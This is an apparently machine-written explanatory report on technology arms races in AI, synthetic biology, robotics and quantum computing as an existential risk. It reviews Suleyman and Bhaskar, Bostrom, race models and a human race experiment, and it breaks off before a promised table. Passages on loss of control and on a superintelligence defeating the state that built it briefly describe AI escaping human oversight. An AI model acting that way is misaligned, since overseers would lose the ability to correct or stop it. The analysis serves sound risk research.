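# Arms races in AI, synthetic biology, robotics and quantum computing, and weapons of mass destruction as an existential risk

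## What the combined risk is and how the argument runs

Governments and companies are competing to lead in artificial intelligence (AI), synthetic biology, robotics and quantum computing. Some scientists, philosophers and policy institutes argue that this competition could end in a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. They include nuclear and biological weapons in this risk because the new technologies could help more people obtain such weapons and make governments more willing to use the ones they have. Many also worry that a government not accountable to voters, judges or a parliament may take risks that its citizens would have refused.

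On this view, the danger comes from several technologies together, and their combined risk is greater than the sum of their separate risks. Suppose, for illustration, that a war between great powers and an engineered pandemic each had a one in ten chance of happening. If the two were unrelated, the chance of both would be one in a hundred. If a war raised the chance of the pandemic to one in two, the chance of both would be one in twenty, five times as high. But connections can also lower a risk. AI that helps one biologist design a pathogen may help another spot an outbreak early, and a government may become more careful after a bad scare. So proponents have to show, for each connection, that it makes the technologies more dangerous.

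### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The online essay *What is existential security* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's definition, which covers three forms: extinction, irreversible collapse, and inescapable dystopia. A global catastrophe does serious harm worldwide, but humanity could recover from it.

Some researchers draw such lines by counting deaths, with 100 million as one threshold for a catastrophe. Rickli and Vllasi (2025), in *The Weaponization of Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on Global Risk*, object that any such number is arbitrary, since a disaster that killed 99 million people would fall just short of it. They prefer to judge a disaster by which vital functions it destroys, and they use the word "existential" for threats to the survival of any entity, including a single organisation.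 This looser usage can easily mislead, because showing that a threat could end a state does not show that it could end humanity.

A risk factor is a condition, such as war between great powers, that makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. Smoking is a similar risk factor in public health because it increases the harm from many diseases without being a disease. Weapons of mass destruction are nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons. Radiological weapons scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

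An arms race is a competition in which each side builds up a capability mainly because a rival is doing so, or because it believes a rival is. Arms races often arise from a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive measures make another feel threatened and respond in kind. Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives an example from the Cold War. Each superpower wanted a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, because an enemy who expects retaliation has little reason to attack. Missiles in hardened underground silos could provide it. But a state with enough of those missiles might also be able to destroy the other side's forces in a surprise attack, so missiles that one side built for deterrence looked to the other like preparation for war.

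### The four links

The combined argument has four links, and each could hold or fail without the others.

1. Racing erodes caution. A government or company that fears falling behind skips a test or takes a gamble that it would otherwise have refused. Rivals who slow down anyway, or who agree on limits and keep to them, would count against this.
2. New technology makes mass destruction easier. For AI the relevant measure is uplift: how much better a person does at a dangerous task with an AI system than with ordinary tools. If a textbook and a search engine would have served as well, there is no uplift.
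3. Weak democratic checks let it happen. Democratic breakdown is the loss of free elections, independent courts or civilian control of force, whether gradual or by coup. An awkward fact for this link is that the only country to have used nuclear weapons in war was a democracy.
4. The harm is permanent. A disaster could kill hundreds of millions of people and still be a global catastrophe rather than an existential one, if the survivors could rebuild.

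A pathway is a sequence of links leading from a technology race to a catastrophe. Some pathways skip a link. For example, a terrorist group that makes a biological weapon does not need a coup, and two governments could start a nuclear war by mistake with weapons designed decades ago. A pathway that needs all four links is less likely than any one of them alone.

### *The Coming Wave*

The fullest popular statement of the argument is *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later became chief executive of Microsoft AI, and Michael Bhaskar, a writer and publisher. Suleyman and Bhaskar describe a single wave of invention with AI and synthetic biology at its centre, and robotics and quantum computing among the technologies around them.

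AI is software that does work which used to require human thought. Current systems write programs, analyse data and act as agents, carrying out long tasks with little supervision. Fears about AI's future centre on superintelligence and loss of control. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests.

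Synthetic biology is the design of new organisms or the redesign of existing ones. Biologists can read DNA, edit it and print new strands. Reading a human genome cost $1 billion in 2003 and well under $1,000 by 2022, according to Suleyman and Bhaskar. Cindy Vestergaard (2025), in *A Critical Juncture*, credits the field with a large part in the speed of the COVID-19 vaccines, the first of which was ready for trial 66 days after the virus's genome was published.

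Robotics lets software act on the physical world. Robots already plant and harvest crops, and they can move together as a swarm. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision.

Of the four technologies, quantum computing has the least direct role in the argument. Quantum computers use the behaviour of matter at the subatomic scale to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary machines. Google announced in 2019 that its machine had finished in seconds a calculation that would have taken a conventional computer ten thousand years. Vestergaard notes that most analysts expect quantum technologies to improve existing military capabilities, such as sensing and secure communication, rather than produce weapons of their own.

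Suleyman and Bhaskar ask whether anyone can contain these technologies, which means being able to monitor, curtail and if necessary close them down. They argue that almost every important invention in history became cheaper and easier to use and then spread. They count nuclear weapons as a partial exception, which they attribute to deliberate policy and to the cost and difficulty of building a bomb. They think four features make the present wave harder to contain. The first is asymmetry, meaning that a small group, or even a single altered gene or program, can have effects out of all proportion to its size. The second is hyper-evolution, in which designers test and improve versions so quickly that rules lag behind. The third is omni-use, meaning that one tool serves many purposes. In 2020 researchers used AI to sift 100 million molecules and found a new antibiotic. In an experiment that Vestergaard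 recounts, others used a drug-discovery system to look for poisons and had a list of 40,000 toxic molecules in under six hours. Such a list is a long way from a weapon, but a ban on searching for poisons would also affect the search for medicines. The fourth feature is autonomy, the capacity of a system to act without constant human direction. Suleyman and Bhaskar concede that asymmetry and omni-use belong to some degree to all technology, and they treat only autonomy as really new.

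The paper then lists the motives for pressing on regardless: national rivalry, an open culture of research, profit, ego, and the need for new technology to deal with problems such as climate change. It treats national rivalry as special because a government could in theory restrain its own companies and laboratories, but not a competitor abroad. This is its claim that racing erodes caution, though at this point the claim is asserted more than demonstrated.

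Their account of politics begins with a bargain in which citizens grant the state a monopoly of force and expect order and public services in return. "Fragility amplifiers" are uses and effects of the new technologies that weaken states already under strain. These include new kinds of attack, industrial-scale disinformation, autonomous weapons, laboratory leaks and job losses to automation. They argue that specialists know each of these well but consider them one at a time, and so miss their combined effect. A state that is losing tax revenue and public trust is poorly placed to license laboratories or police AI.

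This creates what Suleyman and Bhaskar call the dilemma. If dangerous technology spreads freely, somebody will eventually cause a catastrophe. If frightened governments try to prevent that by watching everyone all the time, the result is a surveillance dystopia, and one large disaster could persuade the public to accept it. Giving up new technology would not avoid disaster either, because societies that stop inventing lose the means to solve their problems and tend to collapse. Suleyman and Bhaskar see a "narrow path" between these outcomes and propose ten steps for staying on it, from technical safety research and the screening of DNA orders to treaties and popular movements.

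The argument is strongest on the spread of capability and weakest on whether the harm would be permanent. At several points the paper predicts an existential threat to nation-states, which is a looser use of "existential" than a threat to humanity as a whole. Its own historical examples show how much worse a catastrophe would have to be to meet the stricter sense. By its figures, plagues in the sixth and fourteenth centuries each killed up to 30 per cent of the world's population and the Second World War killed 3 per cent, and humanity recovered from all three. A dystopia with modern surveillance might last longer than any earlier tyranny, but the paper does not show that it would last for ever.

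### What the reviewers objected to

The most common complaint is about the book's logic. The opening chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and a late one "Containment Must Be Possible". *AI's Wave*, a review by Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs (2024) in *Issues in Science and Technology*, observes that about three-quarters of the book argues that containment is impossible and the rest calls for it anyway. Captain Brad Worley of the US Air Force, reviewing the book for *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, thinks that Suleyman undercuts his appeal for containment by dwelling on failed attempts at it, such as the Ottoman effort to keep out the printing press. A later chapter partly answers the complaint by calling containment impossible "in our current world", which implies that it might be possible if institutions changed. But the argument then depends entirely on the book's ten steps, which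 the reviewers find unconvincing.

Mitcham and Fuchs call many of the proposals naive. Suleyman wants an "Apollo program" for AI safety, but they cite the economist Richard Nelson's distinction between putting a man on the moon, a hard engineering problem with a clear end point, and lifting people out of poverty. They think international AI safety is much more like reducing poverty. They also doubt that any existing or imaginable body could detect and stop dangerous AI projects everywhere, and say historians of technology would find the image of waves simplistic. Worley thinks bureaucracy and cost make most of the steps unattainable, but accepts them as a start for discussion.

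Worley also considers the book alarmist. He thinks it overstates the threat, gives too little room to the possibility that societies will adapt gradually, and says surprisingly little about synthetic biology, which it treats as central. Suleyman's answer to such criticism is that people in comfortable positions avoid bleak conclusions, a habit he calls pessimism aversion. His main example is a seminar on technology risks where a professor said that a single person today probably "has the capacity to kill a billion people". The audience objected that the diseases this would require must be difficult to create and that there must be controls. Suleyman treats these objections as pessimism aversion, but they were also factual claims, and explaining the audience's feelings does not refute them. Vestergaard, who takes the danger seriously, reports that assembling large pieces of DNA and getting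 engineered organisms to work remain obstacles. Suleyman's forecast about the speed of AI has held up better than his critics might have expected. In 2023 he wrote that AI looked set to reach human-level performance across a very wide range of tasks within three years, and it has done so in software work, at least.

Peter Khooshabeh and Robert Underwood (2025), who reviewed Suleyman's book for the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, raise a different objection. They think he is right about the containment problem but wrong to look to the nation-state for the answer. If almost anyone can eventually use an American or Chinese advance, no single state can contain it, and states that put their own sovereignty first will compete when they need to cooperate. This criticism is slightly unfair, because the book includes treaties among its ten steps and says that safety requires working with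 adversaries. But it identifies a real tension, since the nation-states Suleyman wants to rescue are also competing in the arms race.

### Other versions of the argument

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2020, the historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that an arms race in AI, robotics and bioengineering would end all hope of regulating the most dangerous developments. "If we enter an arms race, then the arms race logic takes over," he said, as Axios reported in *How AI, surveillance and biometrics could converge in a tech arms race*. He thought the nuclear case was different because everybody agrees that launching nuclear weapons would be a disaster, whereas countries and companies will believe that deploying AI first gives them an advantage. His worst case was a digital dictatorship that imprisons people because their biological data suggest disloyalty. Yet he also said that nothing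 is inevitable, and pointed out that the Cold War ended peacefully.

Vestergaard, who directs a programme on converging technologies at the Stimson Center, a policy institute in Washington, is more concerned with how the technologies combine. Canada's foreign ministry commissioned her memo for experts on weapons of mass destruction. She separates synthetic biology, which creates new biological systems, from AI, quantum technologies and 3D printing, which speed up work in every field. Most of the danger comes from combining technologies. AI together with automated laboratories, drones and 3D printing lowers the technical and logistical barriers for a hostile group. AI could also help a state falsify the records that nuclear inspectors rely on, and opaque AI inside nuclear weapons systems could make miscalculation more likely. The same technologies can also improve sensors, make supply chain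 tracking more reliable and help trace an attack to its source. Vestergaard calls her survey a preliminary scan of the horizon. It identifies where risks may arise but does not measure how far any barrier has fallen.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which sets the symbolic Doomsday Clock, gave a more recent and gloomier assessment in January 2026, when its experts moved the hands closer to midnight than ever before. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) attributes the move to a "full-blown arms race" among the major powers, the spread of AI through their armed forces, new biological dangers and climate change. The experts also wrote that the rise of autocracy acts as a "threat accelerant" because it hinders cooperation and reduces accountability, though it is not an existential threat in itself. In this report's terms, that makes it a risk factor. Because the clock records the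 judgement of a panel, it is much better evidence of what these experts fear than of how probable it is.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom gives the most precise version of the idea that technology itself could make the world ungovernable. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and he thinks only luck has kept humanity from drawing one.

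Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this as a condition in which states cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from acting illegally, the world has no dependable way to solve problems that need all states to cooperate, and human motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

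Bostrom's best-known example is a weapon that is easy to make. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. A nuclear bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery. Secrecy would have failed sooner or later, because other scientists would have found the same method, and attackers would have begun destroying cities. As an illustration, if ten million people could build such a weapon and one in a million of them wanted to use it, one would expect ten attacks. If only ten thousand people could build it, the chance of even one attack would be about 1 per cent. A more destructive weapon could threaten civilisation even if it were harder to make. A crude nuclear device that took five semi-skilled people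 a year to build might not threaten civilisation, but a disease that took the same effort to make would if a single release could kill billions.

The argument depends on how many people are both able and willing to cause mass destruction. The calculation assumes that the wish to destroy is as common among capable people as among everyone else, and no thought experiment can settle whether this is true.

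A different kind of vulnerability arises when governments are tempted to strike first. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had a fairly secure second-strike capability, largely because nobody could find their submarines. Bostrom imagines a world in which submarines were easy to track and missile launches hard to detect. Whoever struck first would then survive mostly unharmed, or at least expect to, and fear could push a sane government into attacking. Many small harms can also add up to devastation. Bostrom's example is a climate several times more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the real one, in which millions of people, each doing a little damage for ordinary reasons, would together cause a disaster.

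Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is carrying the world towards easily made weapons, and warns of the harm that relying too much on governance could do. The warning is relevant because Bostrom considers worldwide surveillance as a protection. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is well below extinction. It is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. Either would be a global catastrophe by the definition above. Even if Bostrom is right that technology could make mass destruction easier or more tempting, his argument leaves open whether the harm would be permanent.

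Rivalry could also lead to a catastrophic accident. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, correctly calculated that it would not. But in 1954 American scientists calculated that a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo would release the energy of 6 million tons of TNT, or 8 million at most, and it released 15 million. Bostrom asks what the leaders of the Manhattan Project would have done if their calculations had shown a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere, and ten more years of study could have settled the matter. They would surely have wanted to wait, but they would also have feared that Hitler would not, and might have decided to risk the test. Bostrom therefore puts this imaginary disaster in the same class as the tempting first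 strike, because the rivalry would have done as much to cause it as any error in the physics.

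## How a race makes its runners take risks: a model and an experiment

Suleyman and Bhaskar mostly assert the first link, that racing erodes caution. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman tried to derive it from a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; journal version 2016), and much of the later theory builds on or disputes that model. They had AI in mind, but the model applies to any contest with a large reward for finishing first.

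In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Only the winner's safety level then affects the outcome. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of a working AI and a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that ruins every team.

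A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its enmity, which ranges from 0 to 1. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

### Two teams that know each other's capability

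Suppose two teams each know how capable the other is, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. In equilibrium the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Here that is 0.4, which means a 60 per cent chance of disaster.

If the leader tries a safer 0.6, the follower can overtake by dropping its safety to just under 0.4. That gives it nearly a 40 per cent chance of success, worth almost 0.4. Letting the leader win is worth only 0.3 to the follower (a 60 per cent chance of an outcome it values at 0.5), so it overtakes. If the leader chooses 0.4 instead, the follower would have to drop below 0.2 to get ahead, and it would gain nothing, because letting the leader win is also worth 0.2. So 0.4 is the safest choice that still keeps the follower behind. The more capable team wins in any case, and the danger arises because it gives up precautions to make sure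 of winning.

The chance of disaster changes quickly with both numbers:

| Enmity | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.2 | Lead of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |

Enmity in this model is what a team would lose by a rival's success, divided by what it would lose by a disaster. A team that thought disaster five times as bad as defeat would have an enmity of 0.2, and a lead of 0.2 would then be enough for complete safety. The frightening results therefore apply to teams that consider defeat nearly as bad as disaster. A government might think so if it expected a rival's victory to mean subjugation, but it is harder to see why it would if it expected the disaster to be human extinction.

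### More rivals and more knowledge

Leads are partly a matter of luck, so Armstrong and colleagues also work out the average risk when each team draws its capability at random. They do this for three states of information. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
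| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the risk in every row, but the reason depends on what the teams know. If a team knows nothing, its own carelessness harms it only if it wins. Each team wins half the time when there are two evenly matched teams and a fifth of the time when there are five, so extra teams give each one less reason to be careful. When every team knows everything, extra teams make a close second more likely, and the average lead falls from a third with two teams to a sixth with five.

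However, adding teams can reduce the risk if capability matters far more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. For example, when capabilities range from 0 to 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1 per cent. Only weak teams cut corners in that situation, and they seldom win against many competitors.

In later economic models, too, more competitors generally mean more risk. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms moves those resources from safety to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives illustrative figures for the effect of competition. Three rival laboratories go from AI that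 automates software research to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule, the transition takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe is about 4 per cent. These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast, and the 75 per cent is an input to the model. A laboratory that slows down alone reduces the risk much less, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

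The result about knowledge is more surprising, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. Teams are always safest when they know nothing, because a team that cannot tell whether a rival is close has no particular reason to cut its precautions as far as it would in a close race. A team might not know even its own capability. They point out that AI researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

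Knowledge can also reduce risk, since a leader can see when it is far enough ahead to be careful. In the table, two teams run less risk when each knows both capabilities than when it knows only its own. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, describe two opposing effects of information in a model of states racing for a dangerous military technology. States may learn that they are far apart and compete less. An earlier draft, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, adds that they may instead learn that they are close and race harder.

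What rivals reveal also affects the race. Gan considers laboratories that publish every finding immediately, so that none can get ahead. These laboratories slow down to the pace of the common rule. A laboratory that announced how good its systems were but kept its methods secret would give its rivals a reason to hurry without helping them catch up.

### Whether fear of catastrophe can stop a race

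Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of a catastrophe, however bad, would not make the runners stop. In this model, which first appeared in December 2025, two states could each deploy an AI that will either work or ruin them both. Suppose a working AI is worth 100 to the state that deploys first and nothing to the other. Deployment costs 10, the AI has an 80 per cent chance of working, and each state would lose 500 if ruined.

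Deploying first is then worth 80 − 100 − 10, or −30. Waiting is worth −100, because the rival deploys instead and the waiting state faces the same 20 per cent chance of ruin. Deploying is therefore better by 70. The gap would still be 70 if ruin were ten times as bad, because the expected loss from ruin is the same in both cases.

Tan's "suicide region" is the range in which states deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it. With these numbers, it covers any AI worth between 12.5 and 137.5. Doubling the loss from ruin raises the upper limit to 262.5 and leaves the lower limit unchanged, so a worse catastrophe makes the region larger. A state that believes its AI is safer than its rival's has another reason to hurry, which grows stronger the more it fears ruin. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive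 war makes a first strike less attractive.

Tan's remedies are to penalise a reckless winner and to guarantee the loser a share of the gains. In the example, the loser's share would have to be about 48 per cent for the states to wait until deployment was worth the risk for the two of them combined.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result. In their model, two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment, and each can see what the other does. Safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, both firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The outcome depends on the hazard, which is the probability of disaster per unit of time while the firms race.

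One of their examples, simplified to a constant hazard, shows where the boundaries come from. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, each firm's profits grow faster by 0.5 per unit of time, so both race when the hazard is below 0.5. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more, a growth rate of 1, because it also loses ground. When the hazard is above 1, the leader does better to slow down even at that loss, so restraint is the only possible outcome. Between 0.5 and 1, the firms may either race or show restraint. Both would be better off keeping pace with safety research, but each will race if it expects the other to. Even when restraint is possible, it may come too late, because a leader that is already far beyond what safety research can handle does best to keep going.

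The heads of two AI companies have described something like the middle case. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. The paper suggests why. When each firm has little trust that its rival is rational enough to stop, both keep going until disaster strikes.

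Secrecy makes restraint harder in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In the middle range, a firm that can hide its progress for long enough builds a lead before its rival can respond, and mutual restraint collapses. The model by Armstrong and colleagues leads to nearly the opposite advice about secrecy. Their teams choose a safety level once and never see the consequences, so knowing about a rival can only change how much safety they give up. When firms can respond to each other, that knowledge also lets them reward restraint and punish cheating. A model that allows such responses seems closer to real technology programmes, which last for years.

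Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, apply similar reasoning to governments and argue that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium on superintelligence. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition in October 2025. In their model, a state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a state that wins after pausing has none. If two states are equally capable, the winner gets everything, and there is little doubt about what it takes to build the technology, their formulas imply that both states race when they think a catastrophe would be less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. If they think it would be more than about 8.9 times as bad, both pause whatever the other does. In between, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the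 same. If the states are unequal, the leader can also end up pausing while the laggard tries to overtake it.

These models differ mainly in how one side's restraint affects the risk. Tan assumes that it has no effect, because the rival deploys anyway, at the same moment and with the same chance of ruin. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the danger depends on the most advanced firm, so a leader that slows down reduces it at least until the other firm catches up. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses against an equal rival still wins about 18 per cent of the time, and wins safely, so its pause lowers the total risk from 15 per cent to about 12.

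Even that small reduction makes the decision depend on the size of the catastrophe again. The same change would overturn Tan's result. If waiting reduced the chance of ruin from 20 per cent to 15 in the example above, it would be the better choice whenever the loss from ruin exceeded 1,400, or fourteen times the prize, and most people would put the loss from human extinction well above that.

Both assumptions are open to question. A state that had really stopped work could not win 18 per cent of races, so the "pause" in the moratorium model is closer to slow and careful development. Tan assumes that safety improves with time, so waiting would lower the risk if the rival were even a few months behind. Tan accepts that a leader able to verify a long lead could be more careful. The cancellation is most convincing in the last stage of a very close race, and much less so earlier.

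### A race with human players

The models describe what calculating players would do. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simplified race. They ran the experiment online and reported it in July 2026. Of the 471 people they recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338 players in 172 pairs. The average age was 28, and 44 per cent of the players were South African.

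Each player ran a company. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. They saw each other's choices only afterwards. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of Unsafe moves, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

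A player in this game can gain by taking a risk alone, but both players do worse if they always take risks. Over nine rounds at the 90 per cent setting, two players who always chose Safe would collect 59 points each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 7 each. A player who made a single Unsafe move against an always-Safe rival would win outright and could expect about 99.

Players chose Unsafe 64 per cent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, and 56 per cent of the time when it was 60 or 90 per cent. Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their two main predictions in advance, and neither held. Players were no more cautious at 90 per cent than at 60, and their general appetite for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict Unsafe moves. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after seeing how the first players behaved.

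The effect in the paper's title comes from an unplanned, exploratory analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe next were about a third higher for each step they trailed, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 57 per cent. The evidence is thin, because the estimate barely passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.048) and missed it when the analysis left out the player's first move (p = 0.113). When the player's own last move had been Unsafe, the effect reversed, and their odds of choosing Unsafe again were lower the further they trailed.

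Copying the rival was the stronger pattern. In the simpler versions of the analysis, the odds of an Unsafe choice were more than twice as high after the rival had just made one. In the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han had registered, this effect fell slightly short of significance (p = 0.057). Still, the experiment better supports the idea that people become reckless when their rivals are reckless than the idea that they become reckless when they fall behind.

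### From players to governments

The experiment cannot show how much racing itself erodes caution, because every player had a rival. Without a comparison group of people developing the same technology alone, the effect of competition cannot be separated from the effect of the higher pay for Unsafe moves. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, and a reckless winner could not harm the loser. The game therefore cannot show whether the threat of a shared catastrophe deters risk-taking, a question on which Tan disagrees with Roussel and colleagues.

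Governments also differ from two strangers playing for £2. They can negotiate, and they often have to guess what a rival is doing, whereas these players saw every move. A government is also not a single player, and Roussel and colleagues concede that leaders who face elections may favour short-term choices that work against their country's long-term interest. Still, the experiment suggests that risky behaviour can spread between rivals even when neither is unusually willing to take risks. That makes the mechanism more plausible for governments, but it doesn't show how strong the effect would be.

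Using AI models as the players does not help much. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the same game and found that a model could recite the rules but still fail to track the state of the race. Some models changed their moves when the researchers presented the same game in a different form.

Theory also gives a reason to doubt that falling behind affects all governments the same way. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a state that trails in a race for a risky technology. If its rivals are only moderately hostile, or if it is not very capable, the trailing state does not use the technology unless it catches up. In this model, a government's reaction to being behind depends partly on how much it fears the country in front, but the players in the experiment had no reason to fear each other.

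## The race between the United States and China to build superintelligence

When people talk about governments racing to build AI, they usually mean the United States and China. Few other states could pay for the chips and data centres needed to attempt superintelligence. Both governments want their companies to lead in AI, but that is a weaker aim than reaching superintelligence before a rival does. Only the stronger aim fits the models of a contest with one big prize.

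### Whether the two countries are racing

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as the most competent people. President Donald Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insists that the United States is ahead of China and will stay there. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote both in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* but doubt that China is in the same race.

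They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they do not find China obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese bid for superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain from policies meant to beat China. The US government has not always acted as if it were in a race either, and has allowed Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to ship its powerful H200 chip to China under certain conditions.

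The words "in public" matter because a government racing in secret might, for a while, look much the same from outside as one that isn't racing. China's intentions may also matter less than this debate suggests, because a country that keeps improving general-purpose AI for its factories and offices could come close to superintelligence without making it a national goal. Chinese developers make the best AI models that anyone can download, and these trail the strongest American models by some months.

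The evidence shows that the US government believes it is in a race with China, but China may not be racing. Rendall and colleagues warn that if the American belief takes hold, China may feel compelled to race, which would make the belief self-fulfilling.

### The case for getting there first

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely, because if someone is going to build superintelligence first, it should be a democracy. He expected superintelligence to give its owners complete dominance over everyone else, and he feared that an authoritarian government could use it to make its rule permanent. Permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

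Aschenbrenner also argued that racing could improve safety. He wrote that a country with a comfortable lead could "cash in" part of it at the critical moment, using the time to make its systems safe, and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman gives this argument some support, since its leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. In October 2024, Dario Amodei of Anthropic made a related proposal that a coalition of democracies should use AI to gain "robust military superiority".

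Restraint by one side offers little protection if the other carries on, and opponents of racing have to answer that objection. But a lead makes people safer only if the leader is willing to give up some of it to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has announced its wish for global dominance in AI while showing little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what its makers intended. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. Some analysts also think espionage would make any lead short-lived, which would leave little time for safety work.

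The plan also assumes that China would not attack while the United States pulled ahead, and that it would afterwards accept American terms or be defeated with tolerable losses. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) centers its whole case against racing on assumptions of this kind.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two premises behind the race. The first is that superintelligence would give the state that built it a decisive military advantage over every state without it. That state's military power would have to grow very quickly, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual improvement. Superintelligence would also have to undermine the second-strike capability of nuclear-armed rivals. The second premise is that governments understand this and act mainly to ensure their own survival.

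Now suppose the United States starts a project to build superintelligence. On these premises China and Russia would see it as a threat to their existence. They would have to act before it succeeded, since afterwards they would have no defence, and their targets would be data centres and chip factories. Katzke and Futerman find only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger:

- Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence could do, but that contradicts the second premise.
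- It might keep the project secret, which is probably impossible at the necessary scale.
- Its rivals might expect to win the race themselves, but then the race is close and an American victory is far from assured.

An attacker could begin with cyberattacks or conventional missiles instead of nuclear weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman think this option makes an attack more likely, because a government may convince itself to take a step that seems unlikely to bring full retaliation.

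The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely it is, but they observe that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat the state that built it. In theory, control would be hardest to keep during the sudden jump in capability that the first premise requires. Competition would also push a government to build the system before it had adequate means of controlling it.

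Even a government that avoided war and kept control of its superintelligence would face a third danger, to its constitution. The people who directed the system would have more power than courts and legislatures could check, and voters would have no say in a hurried, secret project.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. The difference lies in what a state wants most. These illustrative scores, in which higher is better, show it:

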